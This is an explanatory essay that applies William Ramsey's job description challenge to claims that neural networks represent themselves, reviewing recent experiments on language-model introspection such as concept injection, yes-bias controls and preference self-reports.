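# The job description challenge for claims that a neural network represents itself

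## What the job description challenge asks of a claim that a network represents itself

The philosopher William Ramsey set out the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) for anyone who explains what a system does by saying that something inside it is a representation. A representation stands for something, as a map stands for a town, and cognitive scientists have long explained behaviour by positing such states in the brain. The challenge is to say what such a state does as a representation, beyond what it does as a link in a chain of causes. Ramsey's targets were theories of the brain and the artificial neural networks of the time. Researchers now also say that a state inside a network represents the network itself, or some part of it, and the challenge applies to these claims too.

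*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) gives a clear example. Ye built a small artificial neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights. The network was recurrent, which means it takes in a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of internal numbers, called its hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state. The numbers in the list are called activations. Because each hidden state feeds into the next, the network carries traces of its past inputs.

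Ye's network held 192 of these numbers. It predicted the next reading of a signal with several channels, one of which carried the network's own earlier output. During training, Ye added an extra error signal that pushed the hidden state to show whether the network was acting or quiet, and a simple classifier could then recover this from the hidden state with 95.3% accuracy. After Ye removed the extra error signal, froze the weights and ran the network for another 5,000 steps, accuracy was still 94.9%. In a control network, Ye replaced the actions with random noise that had matching statistics but did not depend on the hidden state, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 53.9%, close to guessing.

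Ye calls the surviving variable a self-representation. By Ye's definition, it must be causal (its presence improves prediction of changes that the network itself causes), readable (a linear classifier can decode it) and persistent (the network's own dynamics maintain it without outside supervision).

The same network can be described without the word "represents". The action changes the signal, the signal changes the hidden state, and the hidden state shapes both the next prediction and the next action. The hidden state stays correlated with acting while this loop runs, and the correlation fades when the loop is broken. This mechanistic description gives the parts, their activity and their causal relations, and leaves out what any state is about. It seems to account for all the numbers above. Ye's three conditions do not settle what "the network represents that it is acting" adds to this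 description, since a variable can satisfy each of them purely through what causes it and what it causes.

### Content and function

On Ramsey's view, a representation must meet two demands, which Facchin (2021) separates clearly in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. The demand for content is that the state be about something, and the demand for function is that the system use the state as a representation. Philosophers call the state the vehicle, the thing it is about the target, and what it represents about that thing the content. *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011) explains that to connect the two demands, the content must be relevant to how the system works, or at least to our best explanation of how it works. Otherwise, there is no reason to call the state a representation rather than a causal relay.

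Philosophers had spent decades on the demand for content, but Ramsey thought they had mostly passed over the demand for function. He illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position means north because it depends in a lawful way on magnetic north. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly and still not know what a compass is for. The compass works as a representation because somebody reads the needle to find out which way to go.

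The compass has a reader, but a brain or a network has no small reader inside it. A theorist who posits one has assumed the ability that needed explaining, while a theorist who leaves it out may end up describing something so ordinary that it no longer looks like representing. Ramsey compares this to a biologist who posits a pump in some organ and, when asked how it pumps, replies that it absorbs a chemical, which describes a sponge rather than a pump. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) gives a similar case, in which a physiologist claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood and supports the claim with an account of nephrons and hormones. That account may explain well how kidneys filter blood, but calling anything in it a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

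The challenge asks whether calling a state a representation brings some explanatory benefit. Ramsey sets aside the question of whether we can describe a system in representational terms, because we can describe even a rock as acting on its belief that it should sit very still. He also sets aside whether we must describe it that way, because a description in terms of physics is always available in principle. Ramsey concedes that judging the explanatory benefit takes a judgement call, guided by our ordinary sense of what maps, signs and thoughts do. Whether that is a fair standard is disputed.

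### Thermostats and firing pins

Ramsey's main case against loose talk of representation concerns detectors, which he calls receptors. A detector is a state that reliably accompanies some condition and triggers a suitable response. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of the same book, Ramsey argues that receptors fail the challenge. Neuroscientists have described cells that detect edges, faces and, in the frog's eye, bugs. Connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks, have similarly taken the units in a network's inner layers to represent whatever input excites them most.

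The argument relies on two mechanical examples. In an old thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and at a set point the bend switches the furnace off. In a gun, pulling the trigger releases the firing pin, which strikes the cartridge.

Both have content, if a well-known theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske is right. Dretske built content out of indication. In the version that Facchin gives, a state V indicates a condition T when T is more probable given V than it is otherwise:

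P(T | V) > P(T)

An earlier version required P(T | V) = 1. Awkwardly, if either of two states of affairs could cause V, then V indicated only that one or the other obtained. The revised version is still not sufficient for representation. Sea level indicates the moon's position but does not represent it, and one sign of this is that sea level can never misrepresent the moon's position. Dretske therefore added a requirement about history, that V must be in the system because it indicates T, whether evolution, learning or a designer put it there. The strip and the pin meet both requirements. Engineers chose the strip because its bend varies with temperature, and gunsmiths fit pins because a pin's contact with the cartridge makes it more probable that someone has pulled the trigger.

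The strip and the pin do not function as representations. The strip passes an influence from the room to the furnace, and the pin passes one from the trigger to the cartridge. Each is a causal mediator, and saying that the pin represents the trigger as pulled does not help explain how a gun fires. Morgan reports a further example that Ramsey uses to show that one can exploit a dependence without exploiting it for information. Someone who plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain hour uses the way the shadow depends on the sun, but only to keep cool. Someone else uses the same shadow to tell the time. The dependence is the same in both cases, but only the person telling the time uses the shadow as a representation.

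The firing pin bears on self-representation more directly than the strip does, because it indicates the state of another part of the same gun. If reliable dependence plus a designed role were enough for representation, a gun would contain a state that represents another of its own states, and so would any device in which one part responds dependably to another. As far as the evidence above shows, Ye's variable is like the pin in that it correlates reliably with something the network does and has useful effects.

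Morgan and Sprevak both point out a gap in Ramsey's argument. The hardware shows that being a detector is not sufficient for being a representation, but this leaves open whether some detectors are representations. Morgan's counterexample is the fruit fly, which has neurons that respond to temperature and steer it away from extreme heat. The fly uses the neurons' dependence on temperature to stay cool, and Ramsey's argument does not rule out that it also uses it to locate sources of heat. Sprevak thinks that an edge detector in the brain could count as a representation through its place in a wider model of the scene. Some philosophers go further and would count many detectors as representations just as they are, a position that *Strong Liberal Representationalism* sets out.

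A sceptic who shows that a state in a network is a detector leaves the claim that the network represents itself unsupported, but does not refute it. Anyone making the claim still has to say what further job the state does.

### What it costs to let detectors in

Facchin collects the reasons that have led many philosophers to deny that detectors are representations. If detectors are representations, so are bimetallic strips, firing pins, and anything else that reliably varies with its surroundings. Ramsey calls this pan-representationalism. It removes the distinction between states that represent and states that do not, and it would make self-representation very easy to find in neural networks, since the parts of a trained network depend on one another throughout.

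Cognitive scientists posit representations as part of what distinguishes thinking creatures from simple mechanical systems, and a notion of representation that also applies to thermostats cannot make that distinction. This may matter little to someone who only wants to know how a network works.

The same person should also mind that the label adds nothing to the explanation, since an engineer can understand the strip completely without it. Such a label can also mislead researchers. Facchin imagines someone who describes a battery as representing how much longer a process can run. That description might lead researchers to study how the battery encodes this content when they should be studying how it stores energy. Similarly, a researcher who has called a hidden state a self-representation may look for a self-monitoring system that the network does not have.

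### Why machine learning invites the challenge

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) observes that people in machine learning often define what neural networks do as forming representations, which makes it trivial to say that a network has some. Practically any causal intermediary between input and output counts as one. Yetman takes this complaint from *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (Ramsey, 2015), which warns that the representational theory of mind is turning into a theory on which states are merely causally relevant to processing, an outlook Ramsey calls "utterly vacuous".

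The usage is easiest to see in work on transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Every token position has its own hidden state at every layer, again a list of numbers, which the layer computes from the hidden states that the layer below it produced. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual way to study these lists, the linear probe. A probe is a small separate classifier. It takes a hidden state h, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and turns the result into probabilities:

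softmax(Wh + b)

Researchers train W and b to predict a label while keeping the transformer fixed. High accuracy means that the label can be decoded from the transformer's activations.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes as testing whether information is "explicitly represented" in hidden states, independently of whether the model uses it. For Ramsey, use is what separates a state that represents from one that merely carries information. The difference matters when a probe's label concerns the network itself. Azaria and Mitchell, whose work *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) cites, found that a model's hidden states can be used to predict whether its output is likely to be false. If a state counted as a representation whenever a researcher could read information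 from it, that finding alone would establish that language models represent their own errors.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat one state as being about another just because the two vary together. A language model performs every task by reading out its hidden states. It does this when it judges whether a review is favourable, and nobody takes that to show that it is inspecting its own representation of favourableness.

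Yetman's remedy is a stricter definition. A state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards z that survives small changes in conditions, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information here means mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) measures how unpredictable R is on average, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable R remains for someone who knows z. Any value above zero meets the condition.

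This definition excludes any state that a probe can read but the network never uses, because such a state plays no part in behaviour even if I(R, z) is high. It is much less clear whether the definition excludes the thermostat. The bend of the strip carries information about temperature, the thermostat switches the furnace according to the bend, the room stays warm through a range of weather, and the strip is part of the mechanism that keeps it warm. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, so anyone who shares Ramsey's view of the strip will want something more. Ramsey's candidate is structural representation, in which a vehicle guides a system because relations among the vehicle's parts match relations in its target, as on a map.

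### What "represents itself" can mean

A claim that a network represents itself must mean more than that the network responds to its own states. In a recurrent network, each hidden state helps determine the next, and in a transformer, every layer after the first takes hidden states as input. Singh and colleagues make this point about transformers and conclude that a second-order state must have content about another state or process, not just take that state as input. Otherwise, any such network would represent itself because of its architecture, and no experiment would be needed to establish that it did.

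Even with feedback set aside, researchers and philosophers might mean quite different things when they say a network represents itself, and evidence that would support one claim can be useless for another.

**Same-state self-representation** is the claim that one state is both vehicle and target. For example, someone might say that a hidden state represents its own magnitude because one of its numbers always tracks the magnitude of the whole list. Intuitions about such cases differ. Ramsey remarks in passing that thoughts could, it seems, point to themselves, while Morgan treats it as intuitive that representations do not represent themselves. Indication can't support a same-state claim, because every state, even a state of a rock, indicates itself perfectly, with P(V | V) = 1. The claim therefore depends entirely on function, on whether the network uses the state for the information the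 state carries about itself.

**Second-order representation** is the claim that the content of one state concerns a different state or process of the same system. Ye's variable fits this category if it represents anything, since its proposed content is the network's action, not the hidden state that carries it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the best-known example in transformers, an experiment by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey added a vector associated with a concept to the model's hidden states, a technique called concept injection, and left the input text unchanged. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected the change. One possible interpretation is that a later state in the model represents an earlier one as altered.

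Singh and colleagues describe a possible rival mechanism in which the added vector makes a hidden state unusually large, and a feature that responds to large hidden states raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's internal states. Singh and colleagues compare this mechanism to the bimetallic strip, which works the same way.

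**A system self-model** is a state or component that represents the whole system, its body or its dispositions. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Plunkett and others (2025) that suggests one. Plunkett's team trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose items such as condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 invented agents. For each agent, the team randomly assigned each of five attributes a weight from −100 to 100, then trained the models on choices that followed those weights, without including the weights in the training data. When the team later asked the models how much each attribute had counted, their answers correlated with the weights that actually drove their choices, at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Without the training, the correlations were near zero (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people like cannot explain the result.

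Singh and colleagues, like Plunkett's team, note that training may have given the models stored knowledge about their own preferences, which they retrieve when asked, without monitoring any choice as they make it. That is a serious objection to a second-order claim about the process of choosing, but a much weaker objection to the claim that the models have a self-model, because a self-model would be a stored description of the system's dispositions. The correlations don't show whether anything in the network depends on that description, apart from the answers to the team's questions.

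## Finding predictions on which the two descriptions differ

Evidence that a network represents itself often fits a purely mechanistic description just as well. To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher needs a case in which they predict different behavior from the network, because more evidence that fits both does not help.

Finding such a case takes three steps. The first is to state the content that the network's state is supposed to have, specifically enough that the claim could turn out to be wrong. "The model is aware of its activations" is too vague to test, but "this state represents that someone has altered an earlier hidden state" is specific enough. The second step is to write down the strongest mechanistic rival, meaning the simplest causal story that would produce all the results so far. The third is to look for situations in which the claim and the rival predict different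 behaviour. It is wise to settle on the rival before the experiment, since a causal story that can be extended afterwards might be made to fit any result.

### Intervention or large activation?

Singh and colleagues sketch how one could find predictions on which the two descriptions differ in the case of concept injection. The proposed content is "my activations were altered", and the rival description is of a detector for large hidden states.

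Suppose an experimenter runs 200 trials (the numbers are invented for illustration). In 100 trials, the experimenter injects a concept, which makes the activation large. In the other 100, the experimenter injects nothing, and the activation stays at its ordinary, small size. The model outputs a report of an intervention on every trial with an injection and on none of the others. This perfect score does not favour either description, because "I was intervened on" and "the activation is large" are true on exactly the same trials.

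The experimenter now adds 100 injected trials in which the activation has its ordinary size, and 100 plain trials in which it is large. The predictions come apart:

| Type of trial (100 of each) | Reports expected if they follow the intervention | Reports expected if they follow size |
|---|---|---|
| Injected, large activation | 100 | 100 |
| Plain, ordinary activation | 0 | 0 |
| Injected, ordinary activation | 100 | 0 |
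| Plain, large activation | 0 | 100 |

Real results would be messier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model reports an intervention on 96, 2, 10 and 88 trials, going down the rows. At a given activation size, injecting a concept raises the rate of reports by only 8 percentage points. A large activation raises it by 86 points with or without an injection, so in this case the reports depend mainly on size.

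Trials of the added kinds take some care to make. Researchers usually measure the size of a hidden state h by its norm, ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If someone adds a vector v with strength α, the new norm obeys

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²

The last term is always positive, and the middle term is near zero when v points in a direction unrelated to h, so a typical injection makes the hidden state larger. The experimenter can avoid this side effect by multiplying the altered state by ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖, which returns it to its original size. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses this rescaling when steering models towards particular answers. The plain trials with large activations must use texts that naturally produce large hidden states, because scaling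 up a hidden state by hand would also be an intervention.

Even if the results clearly favoured size, a defender could still claim that the feature represents size, since the size of a hidden state is itself a fact about the network. But the four kinds of trial show only which condition the reports follow, and something can follow a condition without representing it, as a firing pin follows a trigger.

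### Lindsey's experiment and its four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have changed if the state had been different. If a model describes itself as a transformer because its training data included that fact, the description is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the description internally, so a model that notices its own odd behaviour by rereading its earlier replies does not count. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally registers the fact about its state before putting it into words.

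The last criterion comes close to requiring second-order representation. Lindsey illustrates it with a model stimulated to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation, without having represented anything about itself.

To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked about them, adding the vector to its activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and then identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the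 way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models tested reported an injected thought.

So the reports are unreliable but far from random, and they depend on something absent from the input text. At least on the successful trials, they meet the demands for accuracy and grounding. They also meet the demand for internality if the model must report the injection before naming the concept, because it has not yet written anything from which it could infer the injection.

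Lindsey does not claim to have shown the metacognitive representation directly, but argues that an impulse to talk about dust cannot by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so some further step must turn the impulse into an answer. That seems right, but a feature that responds to large activations and promotes "yes" would also be such a step, and we would not have to describe it as registering a thought about a thought.

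The length of the added vector alone seems to be a poor explanation of these results. If only length mattered, random vectors should have worked as well as concept vectors. Lindsey also injected random vectors, and Opus 4.1 began to detect them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used for the main results. At that length, it reported them on 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey suggests a more selective alternative, a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from what would be expected in context, perhaps only along certain directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looks for the circuits behind such reports.

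### A push towards "yes"

A more mundane possibility is that injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Others found the opposite. *Introspection or Entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that injection raises the score for "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. The post also explains how such a shift can stay hidden. A model turns scores, called logits, into probabilities, and if only "yes" and "no" matter, the probability of "yes" depends on the gap d between their scores:

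P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to d. On a question where d starts at −8, this raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%, and anyone counting replies will see no change. On a question where d starts at −1, it raises the probability from 27% to 88%. A model may be very sure that the Earth is round and much less sure whether it has an injected thought, so a control that only counts replies can miss a general push towards "yes".

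In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared scores instead of replies in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, across eight layers and five injection strengths. Injection pushed the model towards "yes" just as strongly on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment as on the question about injected thoughts. In that model, a general push towards "yes" explains the whole effect.

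The explanation that injection pushes a model towards "yes" works less well for much larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On most unrelated questions, injection hardly changed the replies, and inside the network it tended to favour "no". They then kept the wording of the original prompt but replaced the question with an absurd one, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered "no" without an injection, but with one it answered "yes" on up to 12–16% of trials, compared with roughly 30–60% for the real question. A push towards "yes" in this sort of conversation seems to account for some, but not most, of the effect in Qwen.

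### Adding a manipulated prompt

In Lindsey's design, a model can report either an injection or that nothing happened. A model that reacts to anything irregular would do well, even if it could not tell a change in its hidden states from an odd piece of text. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and started the prompt with a string of obsessive instructions, telling the model, for example, that it could not stop thinking about apples. If the model's reports track irregularity, it will often mistake these trials for injections, which it should not do if they track interventions on its hidden states.

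They could not test the Claude models, whose activations are closed to outsiders, and used five open models instead. For each, they searched for the layer and strength at which the model detected injections best. With only two answers available, three of the models gave these rates of reporting an injection:

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
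| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so its results don't replicate Lindsey's and aren't evidence against them. Gemma's results are the most informative of the three. In the first two columns, it resembles a weaker Claude, with no false alarms and some detections, but it was more than four times as likely to report an injected thought when someone had tampered with the prompt as when someone had really injected one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more strongly, but they also often described the manipulated prompts as injections.

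A model that has only two answers to choose from may pick "injection" for a strange prompt because it has no better option. Singh and colleagues addressed this by adding "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Qwen-3-32B then mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma and the small Llama performed near chance at telling the two kinds of interference apart. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B also performed near chance, leaning towards "injection".

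With another wording, Llama-3.1-70B chose "injection" on 40.2% of injected trials and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6%. On manipulated trials, it chose them 17.3% and 27.7% of the time, respectively. The model was thus more likely to report a manipulated prompt after an injection than after an actual manipulation, as one would expect if injections mainly make it more likely to report interference of any kind. It may also have weakly distinguished the two sources. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% on manipulated trials. But the rates varied a great deal from concept to concept, so that gap is not strong evidence.

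How much this evidence matters depends on the proposed content. It counts heavily against "someone has altered my hidden states", because the reports do not track whether this has happened. It counts much less against "something about my processing is unusual". A prompt that tells a model to be obsessed with apples presumably makes its processing unusual, so a system that monitored itself for unusual processing should respond. Singh and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a true monitor could represent what its states contain without representing where they came from.

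Another of Lindsey's experiments does not answer the critique. Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models got both answers right much more often than chance, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text. But each question specified which kind of information to report, whereas the three-way test requires the model to work out the source for itself. Different components could supply the word and the sentence, as Lindsey suggests, without anything in the network marking one as a thought and the other as input.

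### Changing who the question is about

Lederman and Mahowald tried to separate two explanations in a different way. The first is that models have direct access to their own internal states. The second, which they call probability matching, is that injection raises the probability the model assigns to text about, say, volcanoes. The prompt never mentions volcanoes, so the model assigns it a lower probability and infers that something is wrong. They compare this to realising that you are drunk because the room seems to spin.

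They kept injecting thoughts into the same model but asked it about another one. The model read a transcript in which a fictional model had answered only "Ok", and had to judge whether the fictional model had received an injected thought. If surprise at the prompt caused the reports, the model should report injections as often for the other model as for itself.

The model often did report injections in the other model, about which it had no evidence, so probability matching seemed to be real. But when the injection came about a quarter of the way through the network, Qwen reported injections in itself up to 51 percentage points more often than in the other model. In Llama, the gap peaked at 15 points. The authors first took this as evidence for direct access.

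They later lost confidence in that reading because the prompt about the other model was much longer than the one about the model itself. When they wrote long prompts in which the model read the same transcript and judged whether researchers had injected a thought into it, reports in the early layers fell to about the level found for the other model. Most of the gap apparently came from prompt length rather than the difference between self and other. A short prompt about another model greatly increased reports about that model, though they often remained below reports about the model itself. This leaves some evidence for direct access, but it also shows that a comparison designed to separate two explanations can easily vary something else as well.

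Their work also narrows the content that a proposed self-representation could plausibly have. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Correct guesses tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped injecting once the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Continued steering seems to push the reply towards the concept without any state that represents which concept the researchers injected. If so, "an injected thought about volcanoes" is too specific, and the detections support at most the content "something is out of the ordinary".

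*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the critique by Singh and colleagues with a task that avoids yes-or-no answers. The model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers alter its internal processing of one, and it must choose that sentence's number. The open model OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It could not have reached that score by detecting only that something was wrong, because it also had to identify which sentence was altered.

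Finding the altered sentence could still be a modest achievement. A linear probe on the model's final token position found it 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe was already right on 98.3% of trials while the model was still guessing, and in a network with random, untrained weights it reached 37.2%. The architecture alone thus carries some information about the injected vector to the final position, and training may only teach the model to read it out. The added vector was also four times as long as a typical hidden state. If it points in an unrelated direction, the altered state is about √17, or 4.1, times its usual size, so a mechanism that selected the largest activations would find the right sentence. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task does not rule out introspection but gives little evidence about whether a model can report on the rest of its computation.

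### Predicting labels made from hidden states

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, left the activations alone and asked models to report on them as they were. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to control it. The researchers gave a model sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, averaged the hidden states that each sentence produced, and measured how far the average h̄ lay along a chosen direction w:

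s = w · h̄

Sentences with high scores received one label and those with low scores another. The model was then given a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one, with no explanation of what the labels meant.

Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best when w was the direction separating moral from immoral sentences, and next best when w was one of the directions along which its activations varied most. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and called this part a "metacognitive space".

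The rival mechanistic explanation is that the model classifies the sentences. If w separates moral from immoral sentences, a model that sorts them by morality will get most of the labels right without using the activations that defined those labels. This also explains why the morality direction was the easiest. It explains the results for the other directions less well, since most of them had little to do with morality, unless they also follow something a reader could pick up from the text.

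Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict the labels from the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed it. A token's embedding is the same whatever the surrounding text, so it cannot contain the results of the model's computation. The probes matched the models' accuracy, and for the direction of greatest variation they predicted the labels almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues also changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences and the models would have to rely on their internal states. The models' accuracy then fell close to chance. This drop is the more important result because it suggests that the models had been doing the task from the text, whereas the probes show only that they could.

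Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used labels that are harder to guess from the text. They gave models questions along with false suggestions, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly each answer was present in the hidden states while the model reasoned. To do this, they transplanted hidden states into a separate run of the same model, which was completing a neutral sentence, and checked whether the resulting text mentioned the answer. Let ψ be 1 if it did and 0 if not. The "belief dominance" of an answer b over a piece of reasoning g is then the average over all |g| tokens and L layers:

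BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b)

They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to label new questions, still without explaining the labels. Random guessing would score 0.33. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.42 and 0.48 and Llama-3.3-70B between 0.46 and 0.54. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored between 0.39 and 0.43 and Llama scored barely above chance.

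Singh and colleagues trained probes on nothing but the embeddings of two of the names involved in each factual question. The table shows accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of each label, so that guessing again gives 0.33:

| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own report | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probe on the question's subject and the false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
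| Probe on the true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The columns refer to the answer whose dominance the model or probe had to predict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels can be predicted from the names because some names are much more common than others, and facts about well-known things are harder to override in a model. The comparison slightly favors the probes, since each probe learned from 450 questions and each model from 30 examples. It still shows that a predictor can match the models' performance without using any hidden states beyond the embeddings.

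Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated that the model might be relying on surface patterns, so they injected a hidden state carrying the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. They reasoned that a model relying on surface patterns would not change its predictions. On factual questions, Gemma's predictions of high dominance for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection also disturbs the model's information about the name. If the model bases its prediction on how familiar the name seems, changing that information will change the prediction. It looks difficult to tell the two explanations apart, because that would require making an answer more dominant without altering any other information the model has about it.

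### Privileged access and its limits

These disputes are about privileged access, which means that a self-report depends on internal states beyond what can be recovered from the input. Singh and colleagues require the mutual information I(t; y) between the text t and the label y to be low, and the mutual information I(h(t); y) between the hidden states h(t) that the text produces and the label to be high.

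No ordinary self-report could satisfy this requirement if it is taken literally. Unless someone intervenes on the model, the text determines its hidden states, so anyone with a copy of the model could recover whatever those states contain by running it on the text. The requirement makes sense only if the observer's means are limited. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection if it yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. The labelling tasks fail this standard because the probes on embeddings need little computation and do as well as the models. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no information about what someone has injected.

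In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) prefer a less demanding definition, under which an accurate self-report is introspective if a causal process links it to the state it describes. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcript, which any outsider could also read. The definition is too weak for the job description challenge because a causal relay provides the kind of link it requires.

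Privileged access is not sufficient either. Binder and others trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the behaviour of the first. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on information that its behaviour alone does not reveal. But a model can do this by self-simulation. If asked whether its reply to some question would begin with a vowel, it can compute the reply internally and check the first letter. An outsider cannot do this as easily, but the computation is about the question, and nothing in it represents any state of the model as a state of the model.

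Lederman and Mahowald add that the first model's advantage may come only from sharing training with the model it predicts. An earlier study by Song, Hu and Mahowald also casts doubt on such an advantage. It found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. However, *Me, Myself, and π (2026)* reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their dispositions to respond, on a benchmark meant to exclude simulation in text. A model could still simulate its reply internally. The survey describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, which seems fair.

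Plunkett and others controlled for more of these problems in an experiment where GPT-4o models reported the weights behind their trained preferences. The models made their choices and their reports in separate conversations, so they could not infer the weights from choices they had just made. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75 in both models, in areas that this training had not covered. For preferences that the researchers had not instilled, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. These improvements outside the training data make it unlikely that the models had only learned to recite particular answers.

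An outsider could still estimate how much weight a model gives each attribute by sampling enough of its choices, so even here access is privileged only relative to someone who sees a single conversation. The models may also still be merely retrieving stored facts about themselves. To test this, one could change how a model weighs an attribute while it is choosing, without retraining it, and ask for a report in the same run. The report should follow the change if it is based on monitoring the choice, but stay the same if it is based on a stored fact.

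### What stronger evidence would look like

Singh and colleagues describe three conditions that strengthen the evidence that a state is about the model's own processing. The state should respond across the range of cases that its proposed content covers. Other processes in the network should use the state as information about the network's processing, for instance to hedge an answer or correct a mistake. Experiments should also be able to distinguish the content from the cue that normally triggers the state, as the trials with ordinary and large activations do.

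The injection results are mixed on range. Opus 4.1 detected concepts in every category Lindsey tried. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones, but random vectors worked less well. A state that represented "my processing is abnormal" should presumably respond to random interference too.

The best evidence of use comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model seems to check a word in its reply against its own earlier activations, even when nobody has mentioned injected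 thoughts. This is closer to using a state as a record of what it was about to say than anything in the yes-or-no experiments. A sceptic can answer that the model would behave the same way if it had a circuit that compares the word with earlier activations and promotes "I meant it" when they match.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not settle whether a model has second-order representations. They have no criterion for detecting such representations directly, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another. A model that passed the three-way test would have shown that its reports track interventions on hidden states rather than irregularity in general. But it might have passed by detecting some signature that injections leave behind, and a detector for that signature would be another causal mediator.

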